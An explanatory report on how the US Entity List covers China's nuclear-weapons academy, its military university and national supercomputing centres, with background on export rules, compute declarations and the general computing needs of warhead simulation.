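# Chinese weapons and military supercomputing institutions on the US Entity List

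## What is the Entity List, and what is a compute declaration?

The Entity List is a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it. Hundreds of the listed organisations are Chinese, including those behind some of China's most powerful state-run computers. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) designs the country's nuclear weapons. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, designs the Tianhe family of supercomputers. The National Supercomputing Centers, seven of which BIS has listed, are state-backed facilities that sell or grant computing time to outside users.

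A compute declaration is a government's statement, made under an agreement, of where its large computing systems are, how big they are and what it uses them for. No treaty yet obliges any government to make one. Some proposals for international agreements on advanced AI include compute declarations because training a leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware, and hardware is easier to count than software. The computers at China's weapons laboratory and military university would be among the most awkward for China to declare.

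### How an entry works

BIS published the first list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert American goods into programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

The legal test is fairly low. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, a section of the US export regulations, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They do not have to show that it broke American law or ever bought an American part. US officials also make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said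 it would be and is being used as promised. If a host government persistently fails to arrange these visits, BIS may list the buyer even if the buyer refused nothing.

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations are on the Entity List. According to BIS, its members are officials from Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listed organisation can request removal in writing, but the restrictions stay in place until the committee agrees and a notice appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette.

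Each entry specifies which items need a licence (the licence requirement) and how officials will treat applications (the review policy), and both vary between entries. Many entries cover everything "subject to the EAR", meaning everything that falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. That includes ordinary commercial goods that appear on no control list, so an office laptop needs a licence just as a specialised chip does. Other entries cover only some categories of items.

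An American firm that wants to sell a server to a listed Chinese laboratory must check whether the laboratory's entry covers the server and, if so, apply for a licence. The general exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence are almost never available. The requirement applies whenever the listed body is a purchaser, consignee, end user or freight forwarder, so selling through another company does not avoid it. Officials judge the application under the policy in the entry, most commonly a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. An exporter who ships without a required licence risks civil and criminal penalties.

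### Footnote 4 and chips made outside the United States

Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would miss most of them. The regulations therefore also cover some products made abroad. A foreign product generally falls under them if controlled American components make up more than a quarter of its value (the threshold is lower for a few embargoed countries). Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, it also falls under them if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Since nearly every advanced foundry relies on some American tools, the equipment test applies very widely.

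Footnote 4 is a mark on some Entity List entries that extends the US licence requirement to certain foreign-made chips and related items. Nobody may send such an item to a marked organisation from anywhere in the world, or pass it on within a country, without a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October rule on advanced computing, introduced the mark and widened the foreign-made items that need a licence for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list.

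BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sets out the test for footnote 1, an older mark aimed at telecoms firms such as Huawei. A seller needs a licence if the marked body is a party to the deal, or if the seller knows that the item will go into equipment that the body makes, buys or orders. Footnote 4 works the same way, so a chip sold to an unlisted server maker needs a licence if the seller knows that the servers are for a marked laboratory.

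On paper, this covers even a chip that a Chinese foundry makes on American machines and sells to a marked laboratory in the same city. It is hard to enforce in China, where BIS has no powers of search or seizure.

### What a listing leaves alone

A listing is narrower than what people usually mean by a sanction. It does not stop American companies from buying from the listed body, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. It does not freeze assets; the Treasury does that through its separate Specially Designated Nationals list. Bank transfers to a listed body are not in themselves unlawful, but knowingly financing an illegal shipment is. Joint work with a listed university needs no licence if it is fundamental research, meaning the partners intend to publish the results freely, and nobody hands over controlled equipment or data. BIS does treat any dealing with a listed body as a red flag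 that calls for extra care.

Renting computing time is another gap. An entry covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but a researcher who logs in to a data centre in a third country receives no shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a separate BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

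A listing imposes duties on exporters and re-exporters, not on China. It does not require a listed laboratory to answer questions, allow inspections or disclose what it owns.

### The Affiliates Rule

As the rules stood in late November 2026, a listing covered an organisation's branches and operating divisions but not its legally separate subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. A subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent is breaking the rules, but a listed organisation can still set up a new company and buy through it until BIS discovers the arrangement.

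The Affiliates Rule would close much of that gap. The version that BIS (2025) published on 30 September 2025 automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any entity if one or more listed bodies together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through intermediaries. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed parties whose stakes of 30 and 20 percent together reach the threshold. The test is ownership, not control, so the rule would not cover a firm in which a listed university holds 40 percent and appoints the whole board. It would not cover US companies either, whoever owns them. Where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally applies, and footnote 4 would pass down to subsidiaries in the same way. A company covered because of its ownership could ask the committee to exclude it.

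The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce, and in return China suspended its own new export controls on rare-earth minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, when the truce expires. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice.

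It may not come back in January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported on 26 November that the two governments were negotiating to extend the truce, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet in Miami in December. The suspension was still in effect then.

The rule would matter less for state institutions than its reputation suggests. It would cover companies that a listed academy or university owns, but not a new laboratory that a Chinese ministry founds and funds directly, because the ministry is not on the list and the laboratory may have no shareholders. BIS would still have to find that laboratory and add it to the list.

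### FLOP and precision

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Researchers measure the total work of training an AI model in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second. A machine running continuously at that speed would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk.

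A computer's speed means little without knowing how many bits each number uses. Double precision uses 64 bits per number, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits. Physics simulations usually need this because rounding errors accumulate. A simulation of a shock wave moving through metal, for example, takes a huge number of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, with about three significant digits. It makes a vast number of small corrections to the model, and each is already noisy, so a little rounding error does limited harm.

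Chip designers have to trade 64-bit speed against 16-bit speed, because one 64-bit multiplier takes up as much space as many 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed mainly for AI, has a peak speed of about 34 teraFLOP/s (34 trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic and about 990 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit, about 29 times as fast. The processor in Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer designed mainly for science, is 4 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit. If one machine were built from each chip, and both had a 64-bit peak of 1 exaFLOP/s, the H100 machine would peak at about 29 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and the other at 4.

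The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, would hardly distinguish them. This twice-yearly list includes only machines whose operators choose to submit results, and it orders them by HPL, a benchmark in double precision. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, uses mixed and mostly lower precision and so is closer to AI work, but fewer operators report it. US export rules also leave 16-bit speed out of their definition of a supercomputer, which is a machine that reaches 100 petaFLOP/s (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. The rules control AI chips through separate thresholds. Even 16-bit speed sets only an upper limit on how fast a machine can train a large model, because training also depends on fast memory and fast links between chips.

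### What a declaration would contain

A useful declaration would need at least six fields for each system.

| Field | What the government would state | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Location and buildings | Satellite images |
| Operator | The body that runs the system, and whoever owns or funds it | Procurement notices, company registers |
| Chips | Type, number, and peak speed in both 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic | Sales and factory records, an inspector's count |
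| Power | Electrical capacity in megawatts | Grid connections, cooling equipment |
| Users | Organisations that receive computing time | Access logs |
| Purpose | Kinds of work, such as weather forecasting, weapons simulation or AI training | Job records, if the host shows them |

The fields in a compute declaration are more useful together because they can be checked against each other. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. A government that declared 100 megawatts and only 10,000 H100s would need to explain the gap. Purpose is the weakest field, because an operator can switch the same chips from a climate model to a language model overnight without changing how the building looks. Users and purpose are also the fields a weapons laboratory most wants to keep secret, whereas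 its location and power lines are visible from orbit.

Exporters already use a list of facilities that a government has agreed to have inspected. BIS refers them to the annex of India's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. The annex names the Indian reactors and fuel plants under inspection. India adds facilities by addendum, and there had been twelve addenda by November 2025. The agreement covers only civilian facilities, so the annex does not include India's weapons sites.

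The US can add an institution to the Entity List without China's consent and based on intelligence alone. But a listing restricts only transfers of items under US jurisdiction to that institution. If a listed laboratory builds a supercomputer from chips made without American technology, it breaches no licence requirement and nobody has to report it. A compute declaration would cover that supercomputer whoever made the chips, because China would be committing to declare the computers themselves. The declaration would depend on China's honesty, so the agreement would need a way to check for computers the government had left out.

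The Entity List could also give China a reason to leave information out of its compute declarations, because a candid statement of who uses a supercomputing centre, and for what, might give BIS the facts it needs to list the centre's customers. Negotiators could bar the use of declarations for export control, but US officials would then have to set aside information that they would normally act on.

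## When and why was each institution listed?

CAEP, the nuclear-weapons academy, has been on the Entity List almost as long as the list has existed. NUDT and the seven supercomputing centres were added much later, between 2015 and 2021. US officials announced each addition in the Federal Register, but the amount of detail about the reasons varies considerably between notices.

### CAEP in 1997

The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, listed CAEP on 30 June 1997. Exporters then needed a licence to send CAEP anything subject to the US export regulations. The bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) also added Russia's two nuclear-weapons laboratories and nuclear research sites in India, Pakistan and Israel. Until then the list had named only Bharat Electronics of India and Ben-Gurion University in Israel, according to a news report that the Federation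 of American Scientists keeps online.

CAEP's original entry included its longtime alias, the Ninth Academy, and fifteen of its constituent bodies. Thirteen were in or near Mianyang, in Sichuan province, most of them "Southwest Institutes" of subjects such as fluid physics, explosives and nuclear chemistry. Two of the fifteen, the Southwest Computing Center in Mianyang and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, had computing in their names.

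The notice listing CAEP gave no reason, but a fact sheet from the Bureau of Export Administration cited "risk of diversion to prohibited proliferation activities" for all the new names. The policy behind the listings dated from 1990, when President George H. W. Bush called for more effort against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It allowed Commerce to require a licence for any goods if there was an unacceptable risk that they would be used in such weapons programmes, even if the buyer, unlike CAEP, mainly did other work.

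Supercomputer purchases seem to explain the timing of the list. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that Congress had pressed the administration to publish a list after learning that Russian laboratories had bought American supercomputers and that China had acquired a large number of them. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, called the list a "baby step" that came too late, because some of the organisations on it already had the machines.

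Officials amended the CAEP entry six times between 1997 and 2020. The Department of Commerce's *Export administration regulations*, a rule probably from May 2001, added "902 Institute" as an alias for the Southwest Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry. By 2021 the entry had seventeen aliases, according to the University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities*, which copies Entity List entries to warn the university's researchers.

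The 1997 notice did not set a licensing policy. By 2020, the policy for CAEP, which designs China's warheads, was case-by-case review. Officials weighed each application on its merits, with no presumption that they would refuse it.

### NUDT and the first three centres, 2015

On 18 February 2015 BIS listed NUDT and the National Supercomputing Centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, giving a more specific reason than it had for CAEP. According to its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American multicore processors, circuit boards and coprocessors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, located at the three centres. BIS wrote that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

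In the export regulations, "nuclear explosive activities" include research on nuclear explosives as well as designing, building and testing them, so simulating a warhead on a computer counts. BIS did not say who ran such simulations on the Tianhe machines, when, or how much of the machines' time they took, and it did not name CAEP as a user. It objected to what NUDT had built with the American parts, but did not accuse NUDT of obtaining them illegally. The centres were listed because they housed the machines, though BIS did not specify which centre housed which machine.

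All four entries required a licence for everything subject to the regulations, with case-by-case review. In the same notice, BIS listed seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani network, an Islamist militant group, and set a presumption of denial for them. BIS did not explain why it was more willing to consider sales to the four Chinese institutions, which included a military university. Officials may have wanted to allow harmless sales to centres with many civilian users, but that is a guess.

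BIS published the notice without the usual public comment period. It argued that advance warning would give buyers a reason to rush their orders or to set up additional aliases and change addresses. NUDT did something much like that after it was listed.

### The exascale builders, 2019

By 2019 US officials were worried about exascale computers, which reach 1 exaFLOP/s in double precision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on 24 June, identified three organisations as leading China's effort to build one. NUDT was already on the list, and the rule added the other two, the server maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology.

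BIS wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military uses and users of its computers. The 56th Research Institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army owned the Wuxi institute, whose mission was to support military modernisation. BIS also listed three chip firms because of who owned them, saying that they posed a significant risk of becoming involved in such activities but not accusing them of wrongdoing. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, which held stakes in Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, a designer of server processors, and in Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology. Licence applications for all five faced a presumption of denial.

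In the same notice, BIS reported that NUDT had bought goods since 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not in its entry. BIS added the alias and the addresses to the entry. The alias was roughly the university's Chinese name with its province in front ("Guofang Keji" means "defence science and technology"), and all four addresses were in the same district of Changsha as the original one. But exporters' screening software compares names and addresses, so a half-translated name could get past it.

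BIS also tightened the policy for NUDT from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The change appears only in the table at the end of the notice, not in the explanation before it. The policy for the three centres listed with NUDT in 2015 did not change at the same time. The University of Georgia's copy of the list, whose latest entries date from December 2021, still shows case-by-case review for the Guangzhou centre.

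### CAEP's affiliates, 2020

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), effective 5 June, changed the license review policy for CAEP, the weapons academy, to a presumption of denial and added three addresses to its entry. It described CAEP as the complex responsible for the research, development and testing of China's nuclear weapons, a fuller description than in the 1997 notice.

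BIS also listed ten organisations that CAEP owned, ran or was directly affiliated with, saying they had procured American goods for activities contrary to US interests. Some were trading companies, such as China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation and Sichuan Zhonghe Import and Export Trade. Others looked like ordinary research institutes, including the Beijing Computational Science Research Center and the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research (HPSTAR). One of the ten, Beijing Jincheng Huanyu Electronics, shared an address with CAEP at 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which BIS added to CAEP's own entry that day.

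### Four more centres, 2021

On 8 April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added the remaining National Supercomputing Centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers: Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. Licence applications for exports to all seven became subject to a presumption of denial.

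Some of the centres' aliases and addresses can make them look civilian. The Jinan centre was also called Shandong Computing Center, and the Shenzhen centre was also called Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. One of the Zhengzhou centre's addresses was a room in a university's Institute of Drug Research.

BIS gave the same reason for listing all seven, writing that they had procured American goods and that their work helped China's armed forces, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts, and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" makes this hard to interpret, because the reason would cover both a centre that simulated warheads and one whose only military customer was an army unit that rented computing time for weather forecasts. The headline of the accompanying press release, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to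 Entity List* (2021), refers to military modernisation and "other destabilizing efforts" but not to weapons of mass destruction.

### Footnote 4, October 2022

In October 2022, BIS added footnote 4 to the entries of all the organisations it had listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021: NUDT, the seven centres, Sugon and its three related firms, the Wuxi institute and the three chip designers. They made up 16 of the 28 organisations that BIS marked in that rule. The other twelve were mostly AI, chip and surveillance companies and universities with defence ties.

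CAEP was not among the 28, and neither were the ten affiliates that BIS had listed in 2020. This is odd because BIS justified the mark partly by its belief that some of the marked organisations were developing supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. BIS did not explain the omission. It described the 28 as organisations added between 2015 and 2021, which would exclude CAEP by date, but one of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University, has an entry that the University of Georgia's copy traces back to May 2001. More likely, BIS was thinking of organisations that build computers, host them for others or design chips, and saw CAEP as a customer.

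The omission matters less because BIS created two other controls on foreign-made goods in the same rule, and these apply to any buyer in China. One covers advanced AI chips, and the other covers parts that the seller knows are for a machine above the regulatory threshold for a supercomputer. A foreign-made server processor could still fall outside all three rules if it is too slow to count as an advanced AI chip and is meant for a CAEP cluster below the supercomputer threshold. The same processor could need a licence if it were meant for a similar cluster at NUDT.

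### March 2025 and after

In March 2025 BIS turned to companies that make the servers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities*, a note by a trade law firm, counts 53 Chinese organisations among the 82 additions. BIS's stated aims included keeping China from acquiring exascale computing for military use. Seven of the Chinese organisations worked on quantum technology for the military, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

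Twelve of the additions concerned AI and supercomputing. TechRepublic lists them as six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server maker whose parent company BIS had listed in 2023; the server maker Nettrix; Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin, which all have links to Sugon; Beijing Innovation Wisdom; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. BIS accused the twelve of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese customers with close ties to the military-industrial complex. Former Sugon executives founded Nettrix as a direct result of BIS listing Sugon in 2019. TechRepublic reports that American firms now need a licence to sell to the twelve, but does not mention the review policy or footnote 4.

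The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024 but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. The pause began at about the time of the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. CSIS counted additions up to that June date, so its finding does not rule out later additions or amendments to existing entries. No 2026 change to any of the entries below has come to light.

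| Effective date | Organisations | Reason that US officials gave | Licence policy | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1997 | CAEP, with fifteen constituent bodies | Risk of diversion to weapons proliferation | Case by case until June 2020, then presumption of denial | Not among those marked in October 2022 |
| 18 February 2015 | NUDT | Built Tianhe machines with US parts; machines "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case until June 2019, then presumption of denial | Since October 2022 |
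| 18 February 2015 | Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centres | Housed the Tianhe machines | Case by case; Guangzhou's unchanged in 2021 | Since October 2022 |
| 24 June 2019 | Sugon | Acknowledged military users | Presumption of denial | Since October 2022 |
| 24 June 2019 | Higon and two Chengdu Haiguang firms | Sugon's ownership, direct or through Higon | Presumption of denial | Since October 2022 |
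| 24 June 2019 | Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military ownership and mission | Presumption of denial | Since October 2022 |
| 5 June 2020 | Ten bodies tied to CAEP | Procured US goods; ties to CAEP | Presumption of denial | Not among those marked in October 2022 |
| 8 April 2021 | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centres; Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai design centre | Support for the military, its modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial | Since October 2022 |
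| March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries, Nettrix, the two Suma firms, Henan Dingxin, Beijing Innovation Wisdom and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | AI, supercomputers and chips for customers tied to the military | Licence required; review policy unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The policy for the three centres listed in 2015 is the least certain entry in the table. BIS described no change to it when adding footnote 4 in 2022, but BIS sometimes changes a policy without saying so in its explanation, as it did in the 2019 notice.

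### Other governments' lists

Japan, Canada and Taiwan also list CAEP, according to Base's *Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics*, a page on a commercial site that combines sanctions and export-control lists. Japan's trade ministry keeps an End User List of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Exporters need a licence to supply them unless the goods clearly will not be used for such weapons. Taiwan's list covers exports of strategic high-tech goods. Under Canada's list, scientists who work with a listed organisation cannot get federal grants for research in certain sensitive technologies. Other rules govern Canadian companies' exports.

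Base is an aggregator, and its page covers only CAEP, so it doesn't show whether the three governments also list NUDT or the computing centres. Base also found no match for CAEP on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which freezes assets.

### How much the notices prove

BIS has published little evidence for any of these decisions, and most of it concerns names and ownership. Outsiders can check some of its claims. The TOP500 entries for Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 list Nvidia and Intel processors, which supports the claim that the machines used American parts. Company records can confirm or refute a shareholding, and BIS says Sugon publicly acknowledged having military users. But BIS supplied no document, user list or date to support its claim that computers were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", and for the four centres listed in 2021 it gave only the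 shared sentence.

The stated reason for listing NUDT also expanded in later official accounts. In 2015 it was nuclear explosive activities. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised the same decision as being about "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities", although the 2015 notice had not mentioned any other military simulation. In 2022, BIS added stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles when describing the organisations listed in April 2021. It wrote that the "types of computing facilities" at these organisations are used for such work. These particular machines may well be used that way too, but the notice's wording doesn't establish that.

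Much of the evidence is probably secret, which would explain the silence. In its 2015 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it could not publish the basis for removing a name from the list because the committee that decides relies partly on classified information and sensitive law-enforcement material. The same reason would apply at least as strongly to additions.

The case that prompted the explanation involved SATCO GmbH, a German firm that BIS listed in December 2013 as part of a ring that supplied goods in breach of US sanctions. An unrelated company with the same name complained that the listing was hurting it, and the committee found that no firm of that name legally existed in Bremen, the city given in the entry. It removed the entry after fourteen months. Such a mistake is easier to make about a small trading front than about a military university with thousands of staff,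 and nobody seriously doubts that NUDT exists and works for the Chinese armed forces. How much of the centres' computing is military remains an open question, and secret evidence could support a large share or a trivial one.

The aliases and street addresses are probably the most useful parts of the notices for checking a compute declaration. Outsiders could use them to check the site and operator fields, for instance by finding that two buyers with different names share a building. The stated reasons for listing would help much less with the purpose field.

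China objects to the listings in general terms. After the March 2025 additions, its foreign ministry called them "typical hegemonism" and urged Washington to "stop overstretching the concept of national security", TechRepublic reported, citing the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry also accused the United States of turning science and trade into weapons. In the remarks TechRepublic quotes, it did not deny that any particular company supplied the military.

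China's objection is weakest for CAEP, since any workable concept of national security includes another country's nuclear-weapons laboratory. It is stronger for the Jinan and Zhengzhou centres, because the reason BIS gave for listing them is broad enough to fit almost any computing centre with one military customer. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that an organisation poses a significant risk, so a listing can be lawful and still leave China's objection unanswered. Beijing could support its objection by publishing who uses the centres, or by having them apply for removal and offer evidence, but a government that also runs weapons work on some of the same machines would have good reason not to.

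## What does the nuclear-weapons academy use computers for?

CAEP almost certainly uses its computers mainly to calculate how nuclear warheads behave without exploding them. China's last official nuclear test was in 1996, and since then the academy has had to judge its designs from calculations, laboratory experiments and the results of old tests. It publishes a lot on related physics but very little on the weapons themselves, so any account of its computing has to rely partly on what the equivalent American laboratories have disclosed.

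### From the Ninth Institute to Mianyang

The Chinese Communist Party set up CAEP's forerunner, the Ninth Institute, in October 1958, and a month later attached it to the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which calls it the Ninth Bureau, its tasks were to develop the bomb and to build a research and manufacturing base in Qinghai province, often known as Base 221. China tested its first bomb in 1964. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Mianyang / Zitong*, the government was moving critical defence plants into the remote interior in the late 1960s under a programme called the "third line". The weapons work moved to Sichuan. The academy took its present name in the 1980s and has been based in Mianyang since then. By 2017 it had about 23,000 staff.

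The Project 2049 Institute (2020), a US think tank that studies the Chinese military, describes CAEP as the armed forces' only supplier of nuclear warheads, administratively independent of the state company that builds the missiles. CAEP is neither a ministry nor a state-owned defence company. In 1998 the government put it under the military's General Armament Department. The armed forces dissolved that department in 2016, and the equipment department that replaced it probably took over supervision of CAEP. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996* compares CAEP to a combination of the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

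*China's secretive crash nuclear buildup revealed* (2020), on the website of the Indian disarmament group CNDP, includes satellite pictures marking new research or production areas at the Mianyang complex that had been finished or begun since 2010. The pictures do not show what is inside the buildings, so a new computer hall would be hard to tell from any other laboratory.

CAEP does its warhead design calculations at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, a Beijing institute that also dates from 1958. BIS listed the institute with the rest of CAEP in 1997, but it has continued ordinary academic activities. In 1999 it co-sponsored a workshop on how fluids move through porous materials, and the other sponsors included research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force.

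### What a warhead code calculates

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and then invested heavily in computers to make up for it. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) reviews what the three US weapons laboratories compute and why they keep asking for more powerful machines. The same physics applies to Chinese weapons, so the review is a fair guide to the problems CAEP faces, but not to its methods or how well they work.

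A nuclear weapon explodes in stages, each setting off a larger one. Chemical explosive crushes a shell of plutonium until a fission chain reaction starts, and X-rays from the fission explosion then compress a second component. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of fully fissioned plutonium releases about 20 million times as much. With that much amplification, a small error in an early stage can become a large error in the final yield.

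The calculation starts with the explosive. The simple theory that a mining engineer can use, which treats a detonation as a thin front moving at a fixed speed, gets some quantities, such as pressure, wrong by 10 to 15 percent. That is too much for a device with such tight timing. The zone where the explosive burns is only tens of microns thick, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the assembly around it, and the solid is a mixture of crystals and plastic binder in which thousands of chemical reactions may take place. The laboratories told the National Academies that predicting this in three dimensions would take billions to trillions of cells, the small blocks into which a simulation divides space. Even exascale machines can't run predictive simulations of high explosives, so designers use simplified models fitted to experiments.

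Simulating finer detail takes much more computation. Halving the width of every cell in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. Each time step must also be about half as long, because a wave should not cross more than a cell or so in one step, so the total work rises about sixteenfold. Making the cells ten times narrower multiplies the work by about 10,000.

The code next simulates the implosion. Specialists call this part hydrodynamics because metal under such pressure flows rather like a liquid. The code needs data on how plutonium's density and energy respond to pressure and temperature, which is complicated because plutonium changes its crystal structure several times before it melts. The implosion also produces shock waves much narrower than any practical grid cell, and the flow can become turbulent.

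Then the code has to track the neutrons that carry the chain reaction and, later, the X-rays. This is usually among the most computationally demanding parts. The moving metal can be described by a few quantities at each point, but for neutrons the code must also track energy and direction of travel, which adds three dimensions to the three of space. According to figures from Livermore, one common method of tracking the particles takes 2 to 12 million operations per cell in each step, compared with 20,000 to 100,000 for basic hydrodynamics, and uses up to several hundred times as much memory.

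Nobody knows the inputs to a simulation exactly, so designers run many versions with slightly different inputs and look for the point at which one stage no longer delivers enough energy to start the next. They then compare the safety margin with the uncertainty. These batches of runs use much of the routine computing time.

Stored warheads also change. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so very little of it decays in storage, but each decay damages the surrounding metal and leaves behind helium, which can gather into bubbles. So far, studies have found no measurable change in the metal's properties over decades. The US laboratories still want to calculate the effect, and they also simulate fires, collisions, and the heat and shaking of re-entry.

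### Why 64-bit numbers, and how big the runs are

If the energy in one cell of a simulation rises by one part in 100 million at each time step, 32-bit arithmetic loses the increase, because a 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits and the sum rounds back to its starting value. After a million steps, the computed energy is unchanged, although the true energy has risen by 1 percent. 64-bit arithmetic keeps enough digits to record the increase. Weapons codes add many small changes to large quantities, and these errors can grow because an implosion is unstable.

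Some equations don't need double precision throughout, because a computer can find a rough answer in low precision and then correct it in 64 bits, which is the approach that HPL-MxP measures. AI chips would be useful to a weapons laboratory even for work done entirely in 64 bits, since the H100 is several times as fast as most server processors in 64-bit arithmetic.

Peak speed also matters less to these codes than one would expect from the headline figures. According to the National Academies, the codes often wait for data from memory, and the laboratories run short of memory. The table gives examples from the US laboratories. A node is a single server, Trinity was a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Sierra is one at Livermore. The laboratories call rare, very large runs "hero" runs.

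| Type of run | Nodes | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, two dimensions | 4–32 in an ordinary cluster | 0.1–2 terabytes | 1 hour to 1 week |
| Routine, small, three dimensions | 10–100 in an ordinary cluster | 1.3–12.8 terabytes | 1 day to 2 weeks |
| Larger, three dimensions | 100–1,000 of Sierra, or 1,000–2,000 of Trinity | 64–256 terabytes | 10–100 hours |
| Hero run, Livermore | 3,250 of Sierra, about 75% | 104 terabytes | 5.8 days |
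| Hero run, Los Alamos | 4,990 of Trinity | About 600 terabytes | 3–4 months |

Sierra's peak speed is about 125 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so the Livermore hero run used at most about 5 × 10^22 operations, and in practice far fewer. The EU's threshold for AI models, 10^25 operations, is at least 200 times higher, although AI models mostly use lower-precision operations, which take less computing work.

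The small runs may matter more for a compute declaration. A hundred ordinary servers of the kind in the table have a peak speed of roughly 0.1 petaFLOP/s, about a thousandth of the threshold for a supercomputer under US export rules. If CAEP works in a similar way, much of its everyday design work would fit in a single room of servers that would not appear in supercomputer rankings or be noticeable in satellite images.

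### What 45 tests are worth

None of these codes relies on theory alone. Where the physics happens at too small a scale or is too poorly understood to calculate, programmers put in adjustable numbers and tune them until the code reproduces measurements from real explosions. The tuned code is reliable for small changes to a tested design, but much less so for a new design, a new material or a warhead whose parts have aged. Higher resolution lets designers replace some of the adjustable numbers with calculated physics, which is the laboratories' main argument for bigger computers.

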